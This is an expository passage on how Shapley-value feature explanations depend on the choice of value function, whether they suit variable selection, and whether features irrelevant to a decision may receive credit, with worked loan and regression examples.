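Janzing and colleagues, researchers at Amazon, argue that marginal values are right in principle, not just easier to compute. They distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers entered into the model. A person's actual income and neighbourhood affect each other in complicated ways, but the entered numbers are the only causes of the model's output.

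To find the effect of the income entry, one sets it to the applicant's value and draws the other entries from their usual distribution, without conditioning on income, because changing one entry doesn't change the others. The average output is the marginal value function. This argument doesn't require knowing how the features influence each other in the world. Marginal scores ignore those influences, so they don't predict what would happen if the applicant really earned more, because their savings might rise as well.

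Janzing and colleagues therefore consider Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition of SHAP mistaken and their marginal approximation correct. They wrote their paper partly to discourage other researchers from "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

Janzing and colleagues also defend marginal values against a charge of asymmetry. Suppose f(x) = x₁ + x₂, and each feature is independently either 1 or 2. At (2, 2), the scores are 1 − p and 1 − q, where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second feature equal 2. If p and q differ, the scores differ too, which Sundararajan and Najmi count as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value is further from its average, so it explains more of the difference from the average output. Their reply is convincing if the user wants to explain that difference.

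The main drawback of marginal values is that they depend on the model's behaviour at unrealistic inputs. In the income example, a marginal value function pairs the applicant's income of 1 with neighbourhoods drawn from the whole population. About 16% of these neighbourhoods have a value below −1, compared with only 0.13% among people with that income. This is harmless for f(x) = x₁, because the model ignores x₂. But the training data for a complicated model would include almost no people with this combination of values, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary.

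### The case for conditional values

Frye and colleagues raise this concern in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) and argue for conditional values. The data manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), Yeh, Lee and colleagues give the example of a picture with random pixels replaced by black. If a classifier tends to label such pictures "dog", this tendency may strongly affect the explanation of an ordinary photograph of a dog. Aas, Jullum and Løland also objected in 2019 to treating dependent features as independent, and proposed several ways to estimate the conditional distributions.

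Because marginal scores depend on how a model behaves at unrealistic inputs, people can also manipulate them deliberately. Yeh and colleagues describe 2020 work by Slack and others, who changed a model only at inputs unlike the real data. The model could still make biased decisions about real people while its marginal scores made it look unbiased. Checking its predictions on ordinary test data might not reveal the change.

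Frye and colleagues claim that conditional values resist such manipulation, but Yeh and colleagues disagree. A conditional average divides by the probability of the known values, so when an applicant's values are rare, it magnifies the effect of changes to the model where data are sparse. In an experiment with census records, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a neural network to conceal its reliance on a person's sex. The measured importance of sex fell sharply under conditional values, as it did under marginal and baseline values.

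### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues, including Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They recommend marginal values for staying "true to the model", as when a rejected loan applicant needs to know how the bank's particular model works. They recommend conditional values for staying "true to the data", as when a biologist wants to find genes that affect a disease and may not care which of several equally accurate models the laboratory trained.

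For the first case, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by score and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when they ranked features by marginal scores than by conditional ones. This test strongly favours marginal values by design. The model's log odds are linear in the features, so setting a feature to its average lowers them by exactly its marginal score, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ its average. The test also changes one feature without changing those correlated with it, which a real applicant may be unable to do.

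For the second case, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of the genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to select only one feature from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by their average absolute conditional score recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because the conditional scores gave credit to unselected genes that were correlated with selected ones.

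A biologist could also spread credit among correlated features by keeping marginal values and training a different model. Chen and colleagues also tried an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among such features, and found that its marginal values reflected the correlations in the data better than the lasso's did.

The phrase "true to the data" is also somewhat overstated, because a conditional value function averages the model's output, not the real outcome. If the model predicts a drug response badly, a gene with a high conditional score helps predict the model's output but may not help predict the response.

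Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values can help detect bias, since a model may depend indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded. In the income example, an auditor would see from the conditional score of 0.4 that the model's output is linked to the neighbourhood. They acknowledge that other methods, such as ordinary correlation analysis, can also find such links. The auditor also needs to explain that the score doesn't show that the model uses the neighbourhood directly.

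Readers often can't tell from the name "SHAP" which version an analyst used, and two papers from February 2026 disagree about which one is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) calls the marginal view dominant and says that the most common software uses it. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, call conditional values the standard. Sarpong and Commey think the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation, and want researchers to report it with the scores.

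### Choosing a value function by axioms

According to *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025), researchers have only recently proposed theoretical criteria for choosing a value function. Yeh and colleagues do so by applying axioms to the value function instead of the scores. They want it to reflect both the model and the data, and to stay stable when the model changes in regions where data are scarce.

The robustness axiom of Yeh and colleagues limits how much two models' value functions can differ when the models differ substantially only where data are rare. Let p(z) be the probability density of the data at an input z. If two models f and g satisfy |f(z) − g(z)| × p(z) ≤ ε at every z, then their value functions may differ by at most T·ε for every coalition, where T is a fixed constant. With ε = 0.01, the models may differ by 1 or more where the density is below 0.01, but their value functions may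 differ by at most 0.01T. Yeh and colleagues prove that neither baseline nor conditional value functions satisfy this axiom.

Their other axioms include linearity in both the model and the density, symmetry, and a dummy axiom for features that affect neither of them. They prove that only one value function satisfies the full list:

v(S) = f(x inside S, x′ outside S) × p(x inside S, x′ outside S).

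This value function is the single-baseline value multiplied by the density at the hybrid input, so unrealistic hybrids contribute little. The resulting scores are called *Joint Baseline Shapley*. Yeh and colleagues say that the proof doesn't need their version of completeness, but twice this value function satisfies all the other axioms, so completeness is needed at least to fix the scale.

Joint Baseline Shapley did well in the census experiment, where the importance it assigned to sex hardly changed after the fine-tuning. It also takes less computation than the conditional approach, because a classifier trained to tell real inputs from artificial ones can estimate the density, without estimating a conditional distribution for every coalition.

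The income example shows what the method gives up. With a baseline of (0, 0), the density is about 0.265 at the baseline, 0.066 at each of the two hybrids and 0.152 at the applicant. For f(x) = x₁, the values are

v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 0.066, v({2}) = 0, v({1, 2}) = 0.152.

Income therefore scores about 0.109, and neighbourhood, which the model does not use, scores about 0.043. Neighbourhood gets credit because adding it makes an unusual combination of features more typical. The scores add up to 0.152, although the model's output differs by 1 between the applicant and the baseline.

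Even a constant model, with f(x) = 1 for everyone, gives both features a score of about −0.057, because the applicant is less typical than the baseline. An applicant could not tell from these scores that the model ignores both features. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't satisfy Sundararajan and Najmi's original axioms. Their theorem identifies a unique value function only under axioms that treat the density as part of what the scores explain, and a loan applicant has little reason to accept those axioms.

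### Choosing a comparison by its consequences

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, David Watson (2021) proposes *rational Shapley values*, which use a reference distribution chosen with regard to the beliefs and preferences of the person who will act on the explanation. In one of his examples, two patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical data and both want to lower their risk of diabetes, but Bert doesn't want to eat less carbohydrate and Ernie doesn't want to eat less fat. Watson compares them with different groups, so they receive different scores.

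*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) adds a rationality axiom to the classical ones. Roughly, the axiom requires that no other permitted reference distribution produce scores that lead the person using them to an action with higher expected utility, meaning a better result on average by that person's own standards. The paper claims that only its method satisfies the classical axioms together with rationality. It also states that any valid reference distribution preserves the classical properties, so the choice between distributions depends on the new axiom.

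In the debt example, suppose the applicant will pay off some debt only if debt has a negative score. The group with debts from 2 to 5 gives debt a score of −3, so the applicant pays some off, but the group with debts from 2 to 8 gives it +12, so the applicant does nothing. Reducing the debt from 4 to 3 would raise the model's output by 7. If that is worth the expense to the applicant, the axiom favours the narrower group.

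A range from 2 to 5.5 would also give debt a negative score, about −0.9, and lead to the same action. Expected utility alone doesn't determine which of that range and the narrower one to use, so another rule would be needed to fix the numbers. Watson's method also doesn't settle the dispute between marginal and conditional values, since he computes rational Shapley values with both kinds of distribution.

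The bank would also need to know the applicant's preferences and have a good idea of which action is best. It could then simply recommend that action. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) favours such recommendations and argues that SHAP and many other popular methods don't give actionable guidance. In its proposal, the bank tells the applicant one specific change to make and what the model would return afterwards. The applicant can then compare the benefit with the cost. Under the paper's assumptions, following a recommendation whose benefit outweighs its cost never leaves the applicant worse off.

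### Computing conditional values

The choice between baseline, marginal and conditional scores also affects how hard they are to compute. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) show this in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. For decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that predict a number, baseline and marginal scores take polynomial time to compute when the input measure is a finite data set, but computing conditional scores is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is guaranteed to do it in polynomial time. For neural networks and tree ensembles used as classifiers, they find that even baseline scores are hard to compute.

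Analysts therefore approximate the conditional average. One way is to average the model's output over many samples from an estimate of the conditional distribution. Yeh and colleagues estimate that this takes around 10 to 100 runs of the model for each coalition, compared with one for a single baseline. The other way is to train a second model to predict the first model's output from the known features, since the conditional average is the prediction with the smallest mean squared error.

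The second model can be too flexible. Yeh and colleagues prove that the best possible fit to a finite data set reproduces the exact-matching averages, which give every feature the same score when all values are unique. To avoid this, the second model must smooth over the data, and the scores again depend on how much it smooths.

Training a separate regression for every coalition also takes a long time. Olsen and Christensen avoid this with TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. It takes a new data set as input and makes predictions without further training. They tested it on five real data sets and on simulated data with eight features, where they could calculate the true conditional scores. In most cases it was more accurate than the existing methods. In the rest, it was slightly less accurate than the best one but much faster.

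Methods that assumed a Gaussian or similar distribution did better still when the simulated data were Gaussian, but they became much less accurate when Olsen and Christensen used a different distribution. The study only included data sets with few enough features to evaluate every coalition. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (September 2026) takes a different approach for continuous features, using copulas to describe how features depend on each other separately from how each one is distributed.

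These advances remove some of the practical reasons for preferring marginal values, but they don't answer Janzing and colleagues' objection. In the income example, a perfect estimator would still give neighbourhood an attribution of 0.4, even though the model doesn't use it.

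## Why the Shapley axioms do not justify choosing variables

Because features cost money to collect, a bank may want to use Shapley values to decide which ones to drop, as well as to explain single decisions. The uniqueness theorem can make a Shapley ranking seem like a good basis for that choice. For this purpose, analysts often use a model's predictive accuracy as the payoff instead of its output for one applicant. Let v(S) be the share of the variance in repayment that the best possible model explains using only the features in S. Statisticians call this share R², and the Shapley value divides the R² of the full model among the features.

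The argument for selecting variables in this way has three premises:

1. The Shapley value is the only fair division of a payoff, because no other rule satisfies the axioms.
2. A feature's importance is its fair share of the predictive payoff.
3. The features to keep are the most important ones.

*Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) treats classification as a game with the features as players, and interprets completeness as an "equitable distribution of the total worth" among them.

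### Fair shares and useful features

Suppose annual income and monthly pay are exact copies of each other, and either one explains 0.6 of the variance. Length of credit history explains the other 0.4, whichever other features the bank has. The table shows how much each feature adds to v, depending on how many of the other features the bank already has.

| Other features the bank has | Income | Pay | Credit history |
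|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| One (average of the two cases) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value (average of the three rows) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Credit history ranks first, but a bank that can use only one feature should choose income, which explains 0.6 on its own. A bank that discards every feature with a score below 0.35 would drop both copies of income and lose 60% of the explained variance.

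One can accept the Shapley value as perfectly fair and still reject its ranking of variables. A fair-division rule specifies how to share a payoff, but it isn't evidence about which variables carry information. That evidence is in the value function v, which assigns a value to each of the 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets of n features. The Shapley formula reduces these values to n scores.

Suppose at another bank the three features are independent and explain 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 of the variance. The Shapley values are the same as before, but credit history is now the best single feature. Anyone who sees only the Shapley values has to make the same choice for both banks, so they will be wrong about one of them. The values don't contain the information needed to choose correctly, so better arguments for the fairness of the axioms would not help.

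### What each axiom does to the ranking

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley Values for Feature Selection*, criticise using fair shares to choose features. They use toy games to show that the axioms can work against the goals of feature selection. Their criticism covers completeness, symmetry, additivity and a related property called balanced contributions.

One of their games is about sharing a taxi. Suppose three passengers live along the same road, the fares to their homes are 3, 7 and 10, and a group pays the fare to its most distant home. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6, because all three passengers split the first 3 equally, the two who live farther away split the next 4, and the last passenger pays the remaining 3 alone.

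This is a sensible way to split a fare. If the numbers instead measure predictive value, and each feature contains all the information in the one before it, the last feature achieves the full 10 on its own and the other two add nothing to it. Those two still receive 4 of the 10 points, because completeness requires the scores to add up to 10 and features get credit under the other axioms for what they would have added to smaller sets.

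Completeness also determines how much each row of the income table counts. Given the other axioms, the scores add up to the full payoff in every game only if all coalition sizes have equal weight. Kwon and Zou (2022) drop completeness in *WeightedSHAP*, a method that learns from data which coalition sizes should count most. They identify simple settings in which the Shapley value gives larger scores to less influential features. On several real data sets, the features their method ranked highest recovered the model's predictions better than those the Shapley value ranked highest.

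In the income example, putting all the weight on the first row gives scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, which is the right order for choosing a single feature. Putting it all on the third row gives 0, 0 and 0.4, the loss from dropping each feature from the full set. The first scores add up to 1.6 and the second to 0.4, so neither set of scores is complete.

*Symmetry* requires equal scores for income and pay, but a good selection keeps one and drops the other. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a version of symmetry that suits selection: if an optimal set contains income but not pay, replacing income with pay gives another optimal set. Feature-selection methods satisfy this condition and an analogue of the dummy axiom. They don't appear to satisfy any analogue of completeness or additivity, and the properties they do have are too weak to determine a unique method, so the uniqueness theorem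 has no obvious counterpart for selection.

*Balanced contributions* means that removing pay changes income's score by as much as removing income changes pay's score. Suppose pay is now only a rough copy of income. Pay explains 0.4 on its own, but adds nothing once the bank knows income. The Shapley values are 0.4 for income and 0.2 for pay, so each feature loses 0.2 because of the other: income falls from 0.6 and pay from 0.4. But only pay is redundant, because income still adds 0.2 when the bank already knows pay.

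Kumar and colleagues doubt that the axioms suit features, and they object mainly to *additivity*. They find the results intuitive for additive models, but in a product of independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same score regardless of its value. If three such features are 10, 1 and ½, the model returns 5 and each feature scores 5/3. The even split has some justification, since replacing any one feature with its average would make the output zero, but it gives no reason to prefer one feature over another.

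Kumar and colleagues also derive the effect of adding a copy of a feature. Suppose two features are useless separately but together explain everything, so each has a Shapley value of ½. If the bank records the second feature twice, the first feature's score rises to ⅔ and the two copies get 1/6 each. The first feature now ranks well above the second instead of tying with it, even though the bank has no new information.

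The simulations in *Shapley values for feature selection* use the *Markov boundary* as a benchmark. This is the smallest set of features that contains all the information the full set has about the outcome. Fryer and colleagues examine Shapley shares of R², average absolute SHAP scores and SAGE, which applies the Shapley value to the reduction in a model's prediction error.

A Shapley ranking can miss the boundary, as a small calculation shows. Suppose repayment depends on salary plus bonus, which are independent and each have variance 1. The bank also buys an estimate of their sum, with an independent error of variance ½.

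| Features | Variance explained, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Salary alone, or bonus alone | 1 |
| Estimate alone | 1.6 |
| Estimate with either salary or bonus | 1.67 |
| Salary and bonus | 2 |
| All three | 2 |

The Shapley values are about 0.62 for salary, 0.62 for bonus and 0.76 for the estimate. The estimate ranks first although it adds nothing to the other two and lies outside the Markov boundary. Keeping the two highest-ranked features, the estimate and either salary or bonus, explains a variance of 1.67, whereas keeping salary and bonus explains 2.

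No other ranking of the features would give the best set of every size either, because the estimate is the best single feature but is not in the best pair. A bank that wants those sets has to compare sets of features, whatever axioms its scores satisfy.

### The loss from leaving a feature out

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, reject the idea that importance is a share of a payoff. They see no reason why importance should add up across features, especially when features interact. They also question why a score should depend on every possible submodel, when most submodels predict badly. They find the numbers hard to interpret, because it is unclear what a Shapley value of 7.2 means or whether a score ten times as large means ten times the importance.

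Their preferred starting point is *LOCO*, short for "leave out covariates". Let μ(X) be the best prediction of the outcome Y from all features, and μ₋ⱼ(X) the best prediction without feature j. Then

LOCO(j) = E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²],

where E is the average over the population. This is the increase in squared error if the bank drops the feature and trains a new model. When the payoff is the reduction in squared error, the Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO values over all submodels. LOCO also needs far fewer models. Accurate Shapley estimates require a number of submodels that grows in proportion to the sample size, which can mean thousands of fits.

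When income and pay are exact copies, LOCO gives both of them 0 and gives credit history 0.4. Each zero is correct, because the bank loses nothing by dropping only one of the copies. But someone who discards every feature with a score of zero would drop both and lose 0.6. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest also calculating LOCO for groups of correlated features, which gives 0.6 for income and pay together.

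They worry about a different misreading, in which a user sees a LOCO score of zero for income and concludes that the prediction doesn't depend on it. In a linear model, LOCO is the squared coefficient βⱼ² times the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict, so correlation with other features lowers it. With a coefficient of 1, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with one other feature, LOCO is only 0.36. They call this effect *correlation distortion*.

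Shapley values don't remove the distortion. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider d identical features with variance 1. If only the first has an effect, with coefficient β, its Shapley value is β²/d, which is close to zero when d is large. If instead the first has coefficient zero and every other feature has coefficient γ, the first still gets a large score. They give this score as γ²d², but completeness requires the d equal scores to sum to the explained variance, γ²(d − 1)², so each is γ²(d − 1)²/d. With ten features and γ = 1, that is 8.1 instead of 100, which is still large.

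They propose three axioms of their own:

- *Functional dependence*: a feature scores zero exactly when μ doesn't depend on it.
- *Freedom from correlation*: the score may not depend on how the feature is related to the other features.
- *Linear agreement*: in a linear model, the score is βⱼ².

Dividing LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict achieves linear agreement. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, this gives 0.36/0.36 = 1. But the score now depends on the feature's units. Recording credit history in months instead of years divides its score by 144, so the bank would have to standardise its features before ranking them.

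Normalised LOCO is still subject to correlation distortion in some nonlinear models. A further version, *decorrelated LOCO*, satisfies all three axioms. It is the value LOCO would take if the feature were independent of the others but affected the outcome in the same way. Like marginal SHAP scores, it depends on predictions for combinations of features that hardly ever occur in the data. In one simulation, the outcome was five times one feature plus noise, and a second feature was three times the square of the first plus noise. Decorrelated LOCO was much too small in that simulation.

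Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore recommend normalised LOCO as the simplest and most reliable choice. It did better than the Shapley value most of the time in their four simulated examples, each with 1,000 data points and averaged over 100 runs. But they judged the scores by how little correlation affects them, and someone who wants correlated features to share credit might not accept that criterion. When features are perfect copies of each other, the normalised score is 0/0. They argue that a feature's importance can't be estimated in that case, whereas the Shapley value would still give a definite number.

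### Discarding features with small average SHAP scores

Many scientists use another shortcut and rank the features of one trained model by their average absolute SHAP scores. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists ten recent examples. A study of ageing used the averages to identify the top 20 of 48 variables, and a study of wastewater treatment used them to pick 4 of 32 features for closer analysis. According to the paper, scientists often mention selecting features this way but are careful about doing it.

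These averages measure how the model behaves, not how well it predicts. For example, if repayment depends only on x₁ but an overfitted model returns x₁ + x₂, the two features get the same average score when they are independent and have the same distribution. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is worth keeping.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the average is close to zero and an analyst wants to discard the feature. They count this as safe if the model's output can be calculated without the feature. With marginal SHAP, discarding a feature can be unsafe even if its score is exactly zero for every real data point. They used linear programming to find a counterexample whose data points lie on a ring.

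A simpler formula has the same fault:

f(x) = x₁(1 − 4x₂²).

Suppose a quarter of customers are at each of the four points in the table.

| Customer (x₁, x₂) | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Marginal SHAP gives x₁ a score of zero for the customer at (1, 0). If x₁ is added first, the method combines x₁ = 1 with x₂ values drawn from all customers. The average of x₂² is ½, so the output averages 1 − 4 × ½ = −1, which is 1 below the overall average of 0. If x₁ is added second, the output rises from 0 to 1, which cancels the first contribution.

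For every real customer, the output equals x₁. But the average absolute score is 0 for x₁ and ½ for x₂, so an analyst who chose features by these averages would keep x₂ and discard x₁. The best prediction from x₂ alone is always 0, the same as with no features.

The cancellation depends on what the model does at points such as (1, 1), where there are no customers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore average over the *product of the marginals*, a distribution in which each feature keeps its usual frequencies but is independent of the others. They prove that a feature's SHAP score is zero everywhere on the support of this distribution if and only if the model doesn't depend on the feature there. In the example, x₁ scores −2 at (1, 1), and its average absolute score under the new distribution is ½, the same as x₂'s.

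Their general proof uses Lie algebras, but two features need only a short argument. If x₁ always scores zero, the Shapley formula gives

f(x₁, x₂) = (average of f at x₂) − (average of f at x₁) + constant.

The model is therefore a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. The score of x₁ is the function of x₁ minus that function's average. If this score is zero everywhere, the function is constant, so the model doesn't depend on x₁.

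In practice, scores are small rather than exactly zero. Suppose a model has n features and returns values between 0 and 1, and the scores for feature i, computed under the product of the marginals, have an average absolute value of at most ε under that same distribution. Then the mean squared difference between the model and some function that doesn't use feature i is less than n²ε.

This guarantee is weak when there are many features. The constant ½ is always within a mean squared difference of ¼, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(4n²), or 0.000625 for 20 features. The mean is also over the product of the marginals, so the error could be larger for real customers if their combinations of features are rare under that distribution.

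The method is easy to apply. The analyst shuffles each column of the data table separately, runs KernelSHAP (the most popular way to approximate SHAP scores) on the shuffled table and averages the absolute values of the scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error. The bound holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP scores badly.

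Shuffling makes it safer to discard a feature with a very small score, but it doesn't show that a feature with a large score is needed. In the example, x₂ still has an average score of ½, although the outputs for all real customers can be calculated without it. The analyst would keep x₂ only because of inputs that never occur.

The guarantee also applies to only one trained model, and retraining may produce another that relies on the discarded feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods for selecting features exist, and offer their procedure as a correction for people who already use averaged SHAP scores.

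### A single axiom for importance and selection

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, keep the idea of an axiom but choose one with selection in mind. Their *minimal axiom* requires that a feature's importance be zero if and only if the feature tells us nothing more about the outcome once we know all the other features. In symbols, where ⊥ means "independent of",

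importance of j = 0 if and only if Xⱼ ⊥ Y given X₋ⱼ.

The features with non-zero importance are then exactly the Markov boundary.

The dummy axiom is much weaker, because it guarantees a feature a score of zero only if the feature adds nothing to any coalition. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give an example with two features that have a correlation of 0.6, where only one affects the outcome. The other feature explains 0.6² = 0.36 of the variance on its own and nothing more once the first is known, so its Shapley value is 0.18 of the total. They also estimated a non-zero score for it with SAGE, using 10,000 samples in each of 100 repetitions.

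They criticise Verdinelli and Wasserman's axioms as too specific to one purpose. For example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area carry overlapping information about its price. Someone who wants to measure each variable's unique contribution may want this correlation to lower both scores, while someone who wants to know how useful each variable is for prediction may not. The minimal axiom allows either choice.

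The minimal axiom is closer to Verdinelli and Wasserman's functional dependence axiom. The two are equivalent when the outcome is a function of the features plus independent noise. They differ when a feature affects only the spread of the outcome, because the feature still carries information about the outcome even though the average prediction doesn't depend on it. An advantage of the minimal axiom is that statisticians already have tests for conditional independence with known error rates. Keeping the ten highest-ranked features does not control false discoveries in this way.

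Reyero Lobo and colleagues also compare existing measures by this standard. The squared coefficients of a generalised linear model satisfy the axiom, as does *permutation importance*, the loss of accuracy from shuffling a single feature. The conditional version of SAGE, which matches the standard Shapley value, violates it. The marginal version is suitable because the ideal prediction model ignores features that add nothing. A model trained on limited data may still use them, so this result doesn't guarantee a correct answer in practice.

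The axiom fails when two features are exact copies. Income and pay each add nothing once the bank knows the other, so both would have zero importance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, so the bank has to remove copies beforehand.

The axiom also determines only which features score zero, so a measure that gives every feature in the Markov boundary a score of 1 satisfies it. In the salary and bonus example, the noisy estimate of their total must score zero, even though a bank that can use only one feature should choose that estimate.

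*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) reaches the same zeros by taking the smallest of each feature's marginal contributions instead of averaging them, as the Shapley value does. In the paper's example, the second feature is the first plus noise, the third is the second plus noise, and the outcome is the third plus noise. Alone, the features explain variances of 1, 2 and 3. Only the third is needed to predict the outcome, but the Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. The smallest marginal contributions are 0, 0 and 1.

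The minimum would fail for two features that are useful only together, because each adds nothing on its own and so would score zero. Zheng and Raskutti exclude this case with a condition called *null monotonicity*, under which a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. They derive it by assuming that the outcome doesn't cause any feature and that the only independences in the data are those implied by the causal graph.

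Those assumptions don't imply the full condition. Suppose two independent features both influence a third, and only the second influences the outcome. The first feature is useless alone but becomes informative once we know the third, because it helps us work out the second. It becomes useless again once we also know the second. The selection is still correct, because under the two assumptions a direct cause of the outcome adds something to every coalition.

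### When the game suits the selection

A defender of the Shapley value can blame these failures on the games instead of the axioms. Fryer and colleagues themselves stress that a feature's relevance depends on how one formulates the game. The defender can then argue that the Shapley value will select features well if the analyst designs the game for selection.

One improvement is a payoff that measures prediction on new data. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, lists feature-selection methods whose payoff is the *validation loss*, the prediction error on data the model wasn't trained on. This prevents a feature from getting credit merely because an overfitted model uses it. This payoff doesn't solve the problem of copies, since the income example already uses a predictive payoff.

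Including the cost of features doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each feature costs the equivalent of 0.35 of the variance. The best choice is income and credit history, which together are worth 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, compared with 0.05 for credit history alone. But by linearity, every Shapley value falls by 0.35, leaving 0.05 for credit history and −0.05 for each of the other two features. The ranking stays the same, and a bank that keeps only features with positive scores would choose credit history alone.

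Recalculating the scores after each removal helps more. If the bank drops pay, income's Shapley value rises to 0.6 while credit history stays at 0.4, so income correctly ranks first. But this procedure fails in the salary and bonus example, where the bank would first drop salary or bonus and keep the estimate.

The defence succeeds in two situations. In one, each feature adds the same amount whichever coalition it joins. Its Shapley value then equals both its value alone and the loss from leaving it out, so the k highest-ranked features form the best set of size k.

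In the other case, the bank has to buy a feature before it knows which others it will have. Suppose the bank is equally likely to end up with none, one or two of the others, and all sets of the same size are equally likely. The expected gain from each feature then equals its Shapley value, so credit history, at 0.4, is a better purchase than income, at 0.3. The reason to buy credit history is the expected improvement in prediction, which does not depend on whether the Shapley value is fair.

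## Whether features irrelevant to a decision may receive credit

A feature can receive Shapley credit even if it adds nothing to the accuracy of a prediction. It can also receive a score for a single decision when the other features already determine the outcome. Since 2023, the computer scientists Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued that such scores mislead the people who rely on them.

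Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income or has no other debt. Let x₁ = 1 stand for a steady income and x₂ = 1 for other debt. The model is then

f = x₁ OR NOT x₂,

where 1 means approval. The applicant is at (1, 1), with a steady income and other debt, and the bank approves the loan.

### Features that settle a decision

An *abductive explanation* is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take, and removing any feature from the set breaks that guarantee. A feature is *logically relevant* to a decision if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation of that decision.

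The applicant's steady income guarantees approval by itself. Having debt does not guarantee it, since the bank refuses people with debt and no steady income. Both features together guarantee approval, but the debt is unnecessary. The only abductive explanation is therefore {income}, so debt is irrelevant.

One can also define relevance through changes to the input. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use the fact that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that one could change to reverse the decision. Here, losing the steady income is enough for a refusal, and the debt belongs to no such set.

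If all four possible inputs are equally likely, the coalitions have these values:

| Known features | Average output | Do they guarantee approval? |
|---|---|---|
| None | ¾ | No |
| Income | 1 | Yes |
| Debt | ½ | No |
| Both | 1 | Yes |

The Shapley value of income is ½ × (¼ + ½) = 3/8, and that of debt is ½ × (−¼ + 0) = −1/8. Debt gets a negative score because learning only that the applicant has debt lowers the estimated chance of approval from ¾ to ½, while learning it when the income is already known leaves the estimate unchanged.

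This does not violate the dummy axiom, because debt affects the decision for people without a steady income. Requiring a score of zero for every feature that is irrelevant to the decision at hand is a stronger demand, and it contradicts completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom together. With 0 and 1 as values, the model can be written as

f = 1 − x₂ + x₁x₂.

Under the three axioms, debt scores −½ for the term −x₂. For its total to be zero, debt must get +½ from x₁x₂, which leaves ¼ of that term's ¾ for income. The mirror-image model, x₂ OR NOT x₁, equals 1 − x₁ + x₁x₂. There x₁ is the irrelevant feature, so x₁ must get ½ from the same term and x₂ must get ¼. No method can split x₁x₂ in the way both models require.

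### Relevant features that score zero

In the loan example, the relevant feature at least has the larger score. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives a small regression tree in which the relevant feature has a score of zero. The tree returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns −½ if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1.

At (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. The average output is ¾ with nothing known, 1 with x₁ known and 5/4 with x₂ known. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output by ¼, and learning it second lowers the expected output by ¼. These changes cancel, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores ¼.

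When outputs are numbers, relevance also depends on how much an output must change to count as different. Létoffé and colleagues set this tolerance at 0.5. At exactly 0.5, however, x₂ = 1 would also guarantee a similar output, making x₂ relevant, so their example needs a smaller tolerance.

The problem isn't confined to models that jump between a few values. In a later overview, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a continuous model of limited steepness with the same fault. An even simpler one comes from writing the tree as a polynomial,

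f = x₁ + (1 − x₁)(2x₂ − ½),

and letting both features take any value from 0 to 1. Because this formula is linear in each feature separately, the averages at (1, 1) are the same as before, and so are the scores of 0 and ¼.

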